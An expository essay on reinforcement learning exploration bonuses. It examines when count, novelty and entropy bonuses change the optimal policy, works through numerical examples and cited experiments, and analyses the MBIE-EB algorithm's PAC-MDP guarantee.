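# Whether exploration bonuses leave the converged policy optimal for the task

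## What an exploration bonus is, and three meanings of "optimal in the end"

In reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can from an environment. Many agents also receive an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting situations they have seldom met or cannot yet predict. An agent that never explores unfamiliar situations may never find the reward its designers care about. But an agent with a bonus trains on the sum of the two rewards, and the behaviour that maximises the sum may not be the best behaviour for the task. Any given bonus therefore raises the question of how the agent will behave once it has finished exploring.

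Exploration bonuses are also used outside mazes and video games. *Count Counts* (2025), for instance, describes a count-based bonus for training language models to reason, scaled so that it does not outweigh the outcome reward.

### The task on its own

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The environment pays a reward r(s, a) and moves the agent to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Here r is the task reward, the one that defines what the designers want (much of the literature calls it the extrinsic reward). A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future, so a run that pays r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

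A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. Its value V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy. Its action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy only afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest V in every state. There can be several of them, but as Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, points out, they all share the same value functions, V* and Q*. These satisfy

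Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V* of the next state), where V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a.

The optimal policy set is the collection of all policies that achieve V*. "Optimal" without further qualification means optimal for the task reward.

The exit example, a task with a single state, illustrates this. The agent stands in a room. If it leaves, it gets a reward of 1 and the run ends. If it stays, it gets nothing and faces the same choice one step later. With γ = 0.9, leaving at once is worth 1, staying for one step and then leaving is worth 0.9 because the reward arrives a step later, and staying forever is worth 0. So the optimal policy set contains only the policy of leaving at once. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the best suboptimal action, here 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

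### Why add anything to the reward

A learning agent does not know r or the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate Q* from the rewards it encounters. If rewards are sparse, it may encounter none. The simplest remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with small probability ε. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that such heuristics suffice in some environments but leave the agent stuck with a poor policy in others, particularly where rewards are sparse and transitions are noisy.

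Suppose the only reward lies behind twenty rooms in a row, each room has two buttons, and the wrong button sends the agent back to the start. An agent that presses at random gets through about once in a million attempts. Until then, every reward it has seen is zero, so it has no basis for preferring one policy over another.

An exploration bonus gives it something to go on in the meantime. The agent trains on

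r + βb,

where b is the bonus (often called the intrinsic reward) and β is a weight that the designer chooses. *MIMEx* (2023) traces the approach to the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, on which an agent gives the benefit of the doubt to options it has not yet tried properly.

The simplest bonus shrinks as the agent repeats an action a in a state s, often as 1/√n(s, a), where the visit count n(s, a) is the number of times it has done so. Exact counts are of little use in a video game, where the same screen may never appear twice, so designers use pseudo-counts instead. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes these as effective counts, inferred from how the probability a predictor assigns to an observation changes after it processes that observation once more. A prediction-error bonus uses the error of a learned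 predictor instead of a count, on the reasoning that a network predicts poorly what it has rarely seen.

The sum r + βb is generally not a valid MDP reward, as *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) points out. An MDP's reward depends on the current transition, whereas a visit count depends on everything the agent has done so far. One way around this is to freeze the bonus at some moment t in training. With b frozen, the sum is an ordinary reward, so one can compare its optimal policies with those for r. The comparison may come out differently a thousand steps later, because the counts will have changed.

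### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a bonus "doesn't affect the final policy" could mean any of these:

1. The optimal policy set is unchanged. The policies that are best for r + βb are exactly the policies that are best for r.
2. The agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy. If training went on without end, the policy the agent actually follows would approach one that is optimal for r.
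3. A real training run gets there. A neural network, trained for a finite number of steps, ends up with a policy that is optimal for r or very nearly so.

Whether the set of optimal policies changes is a question about two reward functions and doesn't involve a learning algorithm. Convergence is a property of a learning algorithm given unlimited time. The result of a training run depends on the network, the budget and some luck. Viteri and colleagues make the same distinction. They study which policies maximise various bonuses, and caution that they are not making a claim about how a learning algorithm performs in training.

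Training can fail even when the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If β = 0, for example, the sum is just the task reward, so its optimal policies are the same, but the agent in the twenty rooms still fails to learn the task.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested a less trivial case. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, and only reaching the goal gave a reward, which was 1. Networks with a memory succeeded in 14 to 20 percent of test episodes. The experimenters then added a reward of about 0.0008 for every return to a tile the agent already knew. With γ = 0.995, an agent that received this at every step forever would collect at most 0.0008/(1 − 0.995), or about 0.16, far less than the reward for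 reaching the goal. An agent that knows the way also gains nothing by delaying, because each extra step loses up to half a percent of the goal's value. Heading for the goal is therefore still the best policy, yet success fell to between 2 and 7 percent. A reward for revisiting is nearly the opposite of an exploration bonus, but the argument that a small extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged applies equally to both, and it was correct here even though training failed.

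In another version of the task, they penalized the agent 1/128 for each step off the path. Without an exploration bonus, no run of any network reached the goal even once in 20 million steps. The agents settled into moving around on tiles they knew were safe. Malegaonkar and colleagues treat the optimum as unchanged because falls are avoidable. Strictly, that holds only for an agent that already knows the path, since one that has to discover it will sometimes fall. But those falls lose too little reward to make staying on safe tiles optimal. With an exploration bonus, one of the networks fell about seven times an episode, losing roughly 0.05 in reward, and reached the goal around 60 percent of the time.

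In this experiment, training failed with rewards that left the optimal policy unchanged or nearly unchanged. It recovered with two bonuses, E3B and NovelD, which the same paper acknowledges are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

In the opposite case, the optimal policy set is wrong at every finite time but the behaviour still converges, which requires a bonus that fades. Suppose an agent picks a throttle setting x between 0 and 1, and the task reward is 1 − (x − ½)², so the best setting is ½. The agent also receives a bonus of x, weighted by β, because it has less experience with high settings. The best setting for the sum is then ½ + β/2. Suppose the weight decays over training as βₜ = β₀(1 − κ)ᵗ, with κ between 0 and 1, as in *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The weight is above zero at every finite time, so the best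 setting for the sum is always above ½. But an agent that always plays the current best setting approaches ½. At a weight of 0.2, it plays 0.6 and loses 0.01 of task reward per choice; at a weight of 0.02, it plays 0.51 and loses 0.0001.

With a finite list of actions, the two optimal policy sets normally become identical at some definite point, because a fading bonus eventually becomes too small to change which action is best. Ties are an exception. If the room in the exit example had two equally good exits, even the smallest bonus on one would remove the other from the optimal policy set, though the agent would still do equally well at the task.

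Lidayan and colleagues prove a result of the throttle kind for bonuses built from a running score of what the agent has found so far, provided the score never falls and has a ceiling. For any tolerance ε, there is a point in training after which a policy that is best for the combined reward is less than ε worse than optimal for the task. This is because a score with a ceiling must eventually almost stop rising, after which its further increases can give one policy an advantage of at most ε over another. The result does not guarantee that the learner will find such a policy.

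### How a bonus can be harmless

One way is for the bonus to shrink to zero. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus, one that never does, may bias the trained policy away from the optimal one, and they want bonuses to fade once the agent understands its surroundings. Count bonuses fade on their own wherever the agent keeps returning. Prediction-error bonuses may not, because a network can't learn to predict pure noise. Lidayan and colleagues compared a fading and a persistent bonus on a task with one state and 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The fading bonus depended on how many different levers the agent had tried so far, and the agent settled on the rewarding lever. The persistent bonus depended on the variety of the agent's last ten pulls, and the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

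A bonus can still affect the agent's behaviour after it has vanished. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that bonuses the agent has already received persist in its estimate of Q, and that reducing the bonus's weight affects only future rewards. The agent has to unlearn the old bonuses before its behaviour reflects the task alone.

A persistent bonus can also be too small to change any ranking of actions. If the agent in the exit example gets a bonus of 0.05 for each step it stays, staying forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so leaving is still best. If the bonus is 0.2, staying forever is worth 2, and the best policy for the sum of task reward and bonus is never to leave. The bonus size and the discount factor together also limit how much task reward the agent can lose to a persistent bonus. A safe size is hard for a designer to choose because it depends on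 the action gap, which depends on Q*, which the agent is supposed to learn. Too high a weight can also make training fail. When Malegaonkar and colleagues raised theirs from 0.03 to 0.1 on the hidden-path task, success fell to zero in both of the networks they tried, although with only one run each.

The remaining possibility is that the bonus adds the same total whatever the agent does. If every policy gains exactly 5 from a given starting state, the ranking of policies from that state doesn't change. Potential-based shaping achieves this by later subtracting whatever it adds now, adjusted for discounting. Such a bonus can be any size and never has to fade, but it may not help the agent learn. Lidayan and colleagues tested a reward with and without this cancellation on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When simply rewarded for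 its distance from the lowest point, the car learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the rewards. The cancelling version left the optimal policy intact but didn't help the car learn it.

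## When a bonus that never fades changes the best policy

With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.05 per step did no harm in the exit example. With γ = 0.99, the same bonus keeps the agent in the room forever. Leaving still pays 1, but a bonus of b at every step is now worth

b + 0.99b + 0.99²b + … = b/(1 − 0.99) = 100b.

At b = 0.05 that comes to 5, against 1 for leaving. Any b above 0.01 makes staying forever the best policy. (Here and below, b is the bonus after weighting, so it includes the factor β.)

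The agent does best by either leaving at once or staying forever. One more step in the room earns b but delays the reward of 1 by a step, which lowers its value by 0.01. This comparison is the same at every step, so the agent never leaves if b is above 0.01 and leaves at once if b is below 0.01. A bonus of 0.011 therefore reduces the task return from 1 to 0, just as a bonus of 10 does.

### How much task reward the agent can lose

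The exit example is an instance of a general limit. Suppose the bonus at every step lies between 0 and some maximum B. Then the discounted bonus total of any policy lies between 0 and B/(1 − γ). Let π* be a policy that is optimal for the task and π⁺ one that is optimal for r + b. Since no policy beats π⁺ on the sum,

task value of π⁺ + bonus total of π⁺ ≥ task value of π* + bonus total of π*.

Moving the terms around gives

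task value lost ≤ bonus total of π⁺ − bonus total of π* ≤ B/(1 − γ).

The agent gives up task reward only if it gets at least as much bonus in return. It can collect at most B/(1 − γ) in bonus, so it can lose at most that much task reward. No smaller limit holds for all tasks. In the exit example with b just above 0.01, the limit is just above 1, and the agent loses 1.

A second step shows when the agent loses nothing. Suppose π⁺ takes a suboptimal action in some state. Even if it acted perfectly from then on, its task value in that state would fall short of V* by at least the action gap. But the shortfall is at most B/(1 − γ). So if B/(1 − γ) is smaller than the smallest action gap in the task, π⁺ can't take a suboptimal action anywhere. In other words, a persistent bonus is safe if

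B < (1 − γ) × smallest action gap.

This condition is conservative. The action gap in the exit example is 0.01, so the condition guarantees only that bonuses below 0.0001 are harmless, although any bonus below 0.01 is harmless there. The limits differ because the agent in the room has to give up another 0.01 of reward for every further bonus. In other tasks it gives up reward only once. Suppose the agent chooses between two doors and can't come back. The left door gives a reward of 1 and leads to an empty room. The right door gives a reward of 0.99 and leads to a room with a bonus of b at every step, starting with the step through the door. Choosing the right door is wrong for the task, but the agent gives up only 0.01 of reward and gains 100b in bonuses. It therefore chooses that door once b exceeds 0.0001, which is the same limit the condition gives.

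Both factors in the condition tend to shrink as γ approaches 1. The first does so by definition. The second does so wherever a mistake merely wastes time, because a wasted step costs a fraction 1 − γ of the rewards that come after it. For the exit example this gives:

| γ | Action gap | Staying becomes best above | Condition guarantees safety below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
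| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Raising γ to make an agent value distant rewards also makes it value a long stream of future bonuses. In the hidden-path experiment, where γ = 0.995, the small reward for revisiting tiles is worth at most 0.16 in total. The same reward would be worth up to 0.8 in another of Malegaonkar and colleagues' tasks, where γ = 0.999 and the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to pick the matching object at a junction. For that task they instead used a reward of about 0.00012, or 0.12 in total, and compared this with the reward of 1 for success. That comparison overstates the margin a little, since success at the end of the longest permitted episode, 845 steps, is worth only 0.43 at the start, but this is still comfortably more than 0.12.

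Caron and colleagues note that maximising task reward plus a weighted bonus is the regularised form of a constrained problem, in which the agent earns as much task reward as it can while collecting at least a certain total of bonus. On this view, a persistent bonus keeps requiring the agent to explore after it has nothing left to learn. When the bonus is based on prediction error, noise that keeps the error high can unintentionally have the same effect.

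### When the size does not matter

The limits above assume the worst-case distribution of the bonus over policies. Some persistent bonuses are distributed in a way that makes them harmless at any size.

The simplest is a constant bonus c at every step, in episodes of fixed length. If every episode lasts exactly T steps, every policy collects c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same goes for a task that never ends, where every policy collects c/(1 − γ). (Rewards that cancel over a run reach the same result by a different route.)

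A constant bonus can change the best policy when the agent controls how long the episode lasts. Suppose the exit example gives a bonus of 0.02 at every step, including the step on which the agent leaves. Leaving at once is then worth 1.02, and staying forever is worth 2. With a time limit of 100 steps, the agent still stays for 99 steps and leaves on the last one, when the reward of 1 is worth only 0.37. To make the constant harmless, the designer would have to continue the episode after the agent leaves, in a state with no other reward, and keep giving the bonus until step 100.

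Policies can also collect different amounts of bonus without changing which policy is best, as long as the task-optimal ones collect the most. In the earlier example of twenty rooms in a row, suppose the agent gets a bonus for its first visit to each room in an episode. The bonus resets every episode, so it never fades over training. But an agent that always presses the right button reaches every room as early as possible, and no other policy can collect more, so the best policy is the same whether the bonus is 0.001 or 1,000.

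If we add a closet to the last room, going in and coming back takes two steps, which at γ = 0.99 reduces the discounted final reward by about 2%. If the bonus for the first visit in each episode is much more than that, the best policy for the sum of task reward and bonus is to visit the closet in every episode, even after thousands of earlier visits.

Malegaonkar and colleagues prove a result of the harmless kind, which they call bonus redundancy, for a pure memory task. The agent watches a sequence of k symbols and then has to reproduce it in reverse. The first mistake ends the episode. Their proposition assumes that

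- the bonus is never negative and depends only on the observations so far in the episode;
- the agent's actions have no influence on what it observes, except that a mistake cuts the episode short;
- the task pays either 1/k for each correct symbol at once, or the same total at the end of the episode, in which case γ must be above (k − 1)/k.

Under these assumptions, the optimal policy sets for r and r + βb are identical for every weight β ≥ 0. The proof compares two runs on the same sequence. In the run with more correct symbols, the agent sees everything it sees in the shorter run and more, so it receives at least as much bonus and strictly more task reward. The condition on γ is needed because, when the task reward comes at the end, each additional correct symbol delays it by one step. The last symbol raises the reward from (k − 1)/k to 1, which is worth the delay only if γ > (k − 1)/k.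 For the ten symbols in the experiments, γ has to exceed 0.9, and it did.

The bonus rewards the agent for making the episode last, as in the exit example, but in the memory task a long episode also means success. In the experiments, neither E3B nor NovelD changed any network's success rate by more than 8 percentage points. The proposition applies exactly to E3B, which rewards observations that are unlike earlier ones in the same episode. It applies to NovelD only up to one extra bonus, because NovelD's bonus also depends on the observation that follows an action.

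On the hidden-path task, the agent's actions determine what it sees, so the proposition doesn't apply, and E3B sometimes hurt performance. When the experimenters gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, networks with a memory reached the goal in 49 percent of test episodes on average. They reached it in 39 percent with E3B added and 51 percent with NovelD. In other versions of the task, E3B's bonus was about 0.02 per step, which has a discounted value of about 1.9 over a full episode of 128 steps. By the loss limit, that is enough to change the best policy. NovelD's bonus was about a tenth as large. Either a changed optimum or disturbed training could explain the drop with E3B, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

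### The entropy bonus

The standard example of a persistent bonus rewards randomness in the policy itself rather than novelty in what the agent finds. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

summed over the actions. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log|A| if it takes all |A| actions equally often (log is the natural logarithm). In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises r + αH, where the weight α is known as the temperature. Soft actor-critic, or SAC, is a widely used algorithm of this type. With a fixed temperature, the bonus does not shrink as the agent learns.

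The best policy for this sum, the soft-optimal policy, has a simple form:

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a′)/α),

where the sum runs over all actions a′, and Q_soft counts future entropy bonuses along with future task rewards. Better actions get higher probabilities, and the lower the temperature, the more sharply the policy favours them.

The loss limit carries over directly. The bonus lies between 0 and α log|A| at every step, so the soft-optimal policy loses at most

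α log|A|/(1 − γ)

of task value. For the exit example with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, that is 0.01 × 0.693 × 100, or about 0.69. The actual loss is much smaller. Solving for the soft-optimal policy gives a probability of leaving of 0.63 at each step and a task return of 0.994. At α = 0.1 the probability of leaving is only 0.11, but the agent still gets out after about nine steps on average and earns 0.93. It never stays forever, because a policy that is certain to stay has no entropy.

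An entropy bonus of any size, however, makes the agent sometimes take actions that are suboptimal for the task. The soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability at every temperature above zero. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as an action's probability moves away from zero, so no action gap can hold the probability at zero.

A designer might try to fix this after training by having the agent always take its most probable action. In the exit example, this works at α = 0.01, where the most probable action is to leave. It fails at α = 0.1, where the most probable action is to stay, with probability 0.89. An agent that had been earning 0.93 by leaving at random would then never leave.

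With continuous actions, such as the speed of a motor, the loss limit no longer holds, because entropy has no lower bound and keeps falling as a policy narrows its range of actions. A state that demands precision can therefore look worse than a bad state where every action is equally good. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) illustrate this with a small task in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1. In the first state, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

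The best policy for the task is to go to the good state and act precisely. But with α = 1, acting precisely reduces the entropy bonus enough to change which state is worth more. The soft value of the good state is about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61, where 0.2 is the width of the range of good actions. The bad state has a soft value of −1 + log 2 = −0.31, because the agent can spread its actions over the whole range. After discounting by γ = 0.99, these become −0.603 and −0.304, so going to the bad state has the higher value from the first state. SAC learned to go there. PPO, a common algorithm that Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned the right policy.

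The two soft values are fairly close, and the exact soft-optimal policy would still choose the good direction about 43 percent of the time. SAC did worse because its policy has a single peak, which must fall on one side or the other. The temperature is also high for rewards of this size, and at temperatures below about 0.87 the soft-optimal policy prefers the good state again. Zhang and colleagues show, however, that for any temperature, one can choose rewards that bring the problem back.

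They also prove a much more general result. One can take any task with continuous actions and insert an extra state before each transition. In the extra state, one range of actions continues the original task and another ends the run. Choosing the widths of the two ranges and the reward for ending the run can make any policy soft-optimal in the original state without changing the task's optimal policy. Doing this in every state yields a task in which the soft-optimal policy earns as little as the worst policy of the original task. The result concerns tasks built to defeat the entropy bonus, so it gives little indication of how often ordinary tasks have this structure.

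In the experiments, SAC with α = 0.2 did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. All three tasks require precise actions at critical moments. The two algorithms differ in more than the entropy bonus, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the bonus caused SAC's worse results. A better test compared ordinary SAC with a version that ignored the entropy terms in its value estimates wherever they badly distorted those estimates. The modified version did better on the vehicle and drone tasks, the only two for which the paper reports its results.

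SAC beat PPO on three other tasks. In one, the agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal, with a reward of 500 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 200 for hitting the wall. It was also rewarded for moving towards the goal, which drew it to the area in front of the wall. PPO's policy narrowed around that area before it found the way round. SAC's entropy bonus kept it trying other actions, and it reached the goal.

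### The case for training on a different reward

So a reward whose optimal policy is not optimal for the task can still produce a better agent. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, propose a framework in which this is expected. It separates the designer's reward, which measures success, from the agent's reward, which guides its learning. In the evolutionary case, success is reproduction, and evolution favours creatures whose internal rewards happen to lead them to reproduce.

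*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2018) formally defines the optimal intrinsic reward for a given agent in a given environment as the one that leads the agent to earn the most task reward when it learns from it. If the task reward is among the candidates, the best candidate can't do worse than the task reward. It can do better when the agent has limits, such as too little computation, too little data or too simple a policy. The central claim of *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, is that a well-designed internal reward can improve the performance of such an agent.

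Suppose an agent in a corridor starts ten steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. It can move forward or back, and it plans by comparing the total reward of every possible sequence of two moves. With the task reward alone, every sequence from the start totals zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing a direction. If it also receives a bonus of 0.05 for every forward move, it goes straight down the corridor. At the last step it enters the goal, because the reward there is larger than any other total it can get in two moves.

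With γ = 0.99, the best policy for this combined reward never reaches the goal. Moving back and forth forever is worth about 2.5, far more than finishing. The agent succeeds because it plans only two moves ahead, too few to discover this. If it plans three moves ahead, it fails. One step from the goal, it calculates that going back and then forward twice is worth 1.08, while finishing now is worth 1.05. So it steps back, returns, and makes the same choice again.

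The optimal-reward argument therefore concerns the third claim in the previous section, about what a real agent ends up earning. On that claim, it is a serious objection to judging bonuses by their optimal policies alone, because every practical agent has limits of some kind. But the optimal policy set is still wrong, and a designer who adds more planning or training may turn a helpful bonus into a harmful one, as in the corridor.

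It also doesn't show that any particular exploration bonus is a good one. The optimal reward comes from a search over rewards for one agent and its environment, so a novelty bonus with a hand-picked weight isn't necessarily optimal. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that the original work searched by trying every candidate reward, which doesn't scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that instead adjusts the reward step by step while the agent is running.

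## Counting visits in a small world: the MBIE-EB algorithm and its guarantee

A designer who can't tell in advance what size of persistent bonus is safe can use a bonus that shrinks with every visit, provided the agent can count its visits. Agents can do this in tabular tasks, which have a finite and fairly short list of states and actions. In *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, Strehl and Littman (2008) introduced an algorithm for such tasks called model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB). It uses a bonus based on visit counts, and they proved a guarantee about the agent's behaviour.

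### How the agent chooses an action

The agent keeps a visit count n(s, a) for every pair of a state and an action. It also builds an empirical model of the task. This consists of the average reward R̂(s, a) it has received for each pair and the fraction T̂(s′|s, a) of its tries that led to each next state s′. Before acting, it solves the equations

Q̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s, a) max Q̃(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a),

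where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. It then takes the action with the highest Q̃. Without the last term, these would be the ordinary equations for the optimal values of the empirical model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and a pair the agent has never tried starts with that value.

Because the bonus is part of the equations, it raises the value of the states that lead to it. With β = 1, a state-action pair the agent has tried four times carries a bonus of 0.5. From five steps away, with γ = 0.99, the discounted bonus is about 0.48, so the agent will cross familiar states to reach it.

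The algorithm also has a cap, m. Once the agent has tried a pair m times, it ignores later observations of that pair, so the averages freeze, the count stays at m, and the bonus stays at β/√m. Strehl and Littman explain that the cap mainly serves the proof, which requires the agent's policy to change only a limited number of times. In their experiments, a very large or infinite m worked better.

An older algorithm, R-MAX, has the same kind of threshold but no gradual bonus. Until the agent has tried a pair m times, it assumes that the pair leads to the maximum reward forever, whatever it has observed. At the m-th try it switches to the observed averages, with no bonus. Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, illustrate the drawback with one state and two actions, one of which always gives no reward while the other always gives the maximum. An R-MAX agent chooses between them at random until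 it has tried one of them m times. Their algorithm, V-MAX, takes a weighted average of what the agent has observed, with weight n/m, and the maximum value, with weight 1 − n/m. Its optimism therefore declines with experience, as in MBIE-EB, but reaches exactly zero at m tries.

### What PAC-MDP means

All three algorithms are PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes"). V* is the highest expected return possible from the agent's current state. Given an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, an algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected return from then on is more than ε below V* on only a limited number of steps. This limit must be polynomial in the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Strehl and Littman set a similar limit on the computing time per step.

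Their theorem for MBIE-EB uses

β = (1/(1 − γ)) × √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2)

and a suitable m that depends on ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which the agent is more than ε short is then at most of order

|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

leaving out logarithmic factors. R-MAX has the same bound up to logarithms.

The guarantee is weaker than convergence to an optimal policy. It doesn't say when the bad steps occur, because the agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the environment and will make mistakes when it gets there. It also judges the agent from wherever it happens to be. If the agent has gone through the wrong one of two one-way doors, the comparison from then on is with the best policy behind that door. And the agent may fall short by a little less than ε for ever. At ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, an agent that always waits one step before leaving the room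 in the exit example satisfies the definition, since it loses only 0.01. (The stronger uniform-PAC guarantee, which covers every ε at once, would exclude this.)

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof begins by showing that the agent's estimates are optimistic. Each time the agent tries a pair, it observes a reward r and a next state s′, and r + γV*(s′) is a noisy sample of Q*(s, a). The agent doesn't know V*, but the proof can still use these samples. Each lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the probability that the average of n such samples falls short of Q* by β/√n or more is at most

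exp(−2β²(1 − γ)²).

With the theorem's β, this equals δ/(2|S||A|m). There are |S||A| pairs and at most m counts for each, so the probability that any of these averages falls that far short is at most δ/2. If none does, the bonus makes up for any shortfall, and Q̃ is at least Q* for every pair at every step.

A pair is known once the agent has tried it m times. For large enough m, the empirical model of known pairs is accurate and their bonuses are small. Rewards more than H steps ahead hardly matter, where H is roughly 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm. So if the agent is unlikely to reach an unknown pair within the next H steps, its estimate of its policy's value is nearly correct. That estimate is also at least V*, so the policy is nearly optimal.

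Otherwise, the agent has at least an ε(1 − γ)/4 chance of reaching an unknown pair within H steps. It can try unknown pairs at most |S||A|m times before they are all known, so it spends at most about |S||A|mH/(ε(1 − γ)) steps in this situation. The required m is of order |S|/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), and multiplying out gives the bound in the theorem.

The published proof has a small gap. It assumes that the agent's model estimates a value of at most 1/(1 − γ) after reaching an unknown pair, but the bonus can push estimates higher. Capping the estimates at 1/(1 − γ) closes the gap, and they remain optimistic because no true value is higher.

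### The bonus that remains

For a policy that rarely reaches unknown pairs, the proof adds up four errors and allows ε/4 for each. They come from the small chance of reaching an unknown pair, the rewards after step H, the inaccuracy of the empirical model, and the bonus of β/√m that remains on known pairs. If the agent collects this residual bonus for ever, it is worth β/(√m(1 − γ)), so the proof requires

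β/(√m(1 − γ)) ≤ ε/4.

A larger m shrinks the residual bonus, but no finite m makes it zero. With the theorem's settings, MBIE-EB's bonus therefore never disappears, although people often describe count bonuses as fading away.

The harm from the residual bonus depends on the task. In Strehl and Littman's setting the task never ends, so once every pair has reached the cap, the bonus adds the same constant to every reward and doesn't change which policy is best. Pairs below the cap have larger bonuses, so if the agent still settles on a policy that uses only capped pairs, no other policy made up of actions it has tried has a higher value in its empirical model.

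Actions the agent has never tried are an exception, because their starting value of 1/(1 − γ) includes no bonus. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a familiar action gives a reward of 0.995 at every step, with a residual bonus of 0.01. The agent estimates that action's value at 100.5, or 100 with the correction to the proof. An untried action that would give a reward of 1 at every step starts at 100, so the agent may never try it.

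The policy can also stay suboptimal because the averages are frozen. Suppose two levers give a reward of either 1 or 0, and the probabilities of getting 1 are 0.5 and 0.501. After the agent has tried each lever 10,000 times, there is about a 44 percent chance that the worse one has the higher average. If m is 10,000, the agent ignores all later evidence and may keep pulling the worse lever forever, losing an average of 0.001 in reward per step. R-MAX can make the same mistake even though it leaves no residual bonus.

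### The exit example with the theorem's numbers

In the exit example, the bonuses end when the agent leaves, so the residual bonus can change the best policy. Treat the room and the outside as two states with two actions each, which makes four pairs, and let γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The theorem's formula gives

β = 100 × √(ln(160m)/2).

As before, leaving is best only if the bonus per step is below 0.01. The residual bonus of β/√m meets this condition if √m is greater than 100β, or

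m > 50,000,000 × ln(160m).

The solution is m ≈ 1.30 billion and β ≈ 361. At a thousand steps per second, the agent would need about two weeks in the room to reach a count of m.

This calculation simplifies the algorithm by giving the agent no bonus outside the room. If the outside were an ordinary state with its own capped bonus, the residual bonuses would cancel. The calculation also ignores the bonus for leaving. If we include that bonus and put the agent back in the room after every exit, the agent starts leaving much sooner, at first about once every 10,000 steps on average. By then the discounted reward for leaving is practically zero. The calculation also requires only that the residual bonus be worth less than 1 in total, whereas the proof requires it to be worth at most ε/4. Even for ε close to 1, that takes an m of about 23 billion.

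The numbers are so large because the theorem covers every task with the given number of states and actions. The factor of 100 in β allows for values as high as 1/(1 − γ), but no value in the exit example exceeds 1. A designer who knew this could drop the factor, which would reduce β to about 2.9 and the necessary m to about 82,000. A designer who also knew that nothing in the room is random would need to try each action only once.

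With a β of 361, the agent is slow to settle on the better action even in Rao and Whiteson's two-action task. By the time it has taken the maximum-reward action 10,000 times, it has taken the zero-reward action about 6,100 times.

Strehl and Littman used far smaller values of β in their experiments than the theorem's formula gives. In RiverSwim, a row of six states, the agent has to swim against a current to reach a reward of 10,000, while a reward of 5 is easy to get at the other end. Of the settings they tried, a β of 0.4 times the largest reward worked best. With δ = 0.05 and m equal to the 5,000 steps of the run, the formula gives about 54 times the largest reward. In SixArms, where each of six levers can open a room with a different reward, the best multiple was 0.8. They placed no cap on the counts in either task.

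The guarantee does not hold for such values, as *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) points out. The paper also notes that PAC-MDP algorithms often explore so much that they earn little reward for a long time, which is why papers proposing them have rarely included experiments without tuning. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. With β = 0.4, the average reward plus the bonus falls below 0.75 about 18 percent of the time, even after many tries. The agent may then switch to a slightly worse action.

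### What happens if the bonus fades faster

The average of n independent payoffs typically has an error proportional to 1/√n. A bonus of β/√n shrinks at the same rate, so a large enough β covers the likely error at every count. If the bonus shrank faster, the likely error would eventually exceed it.

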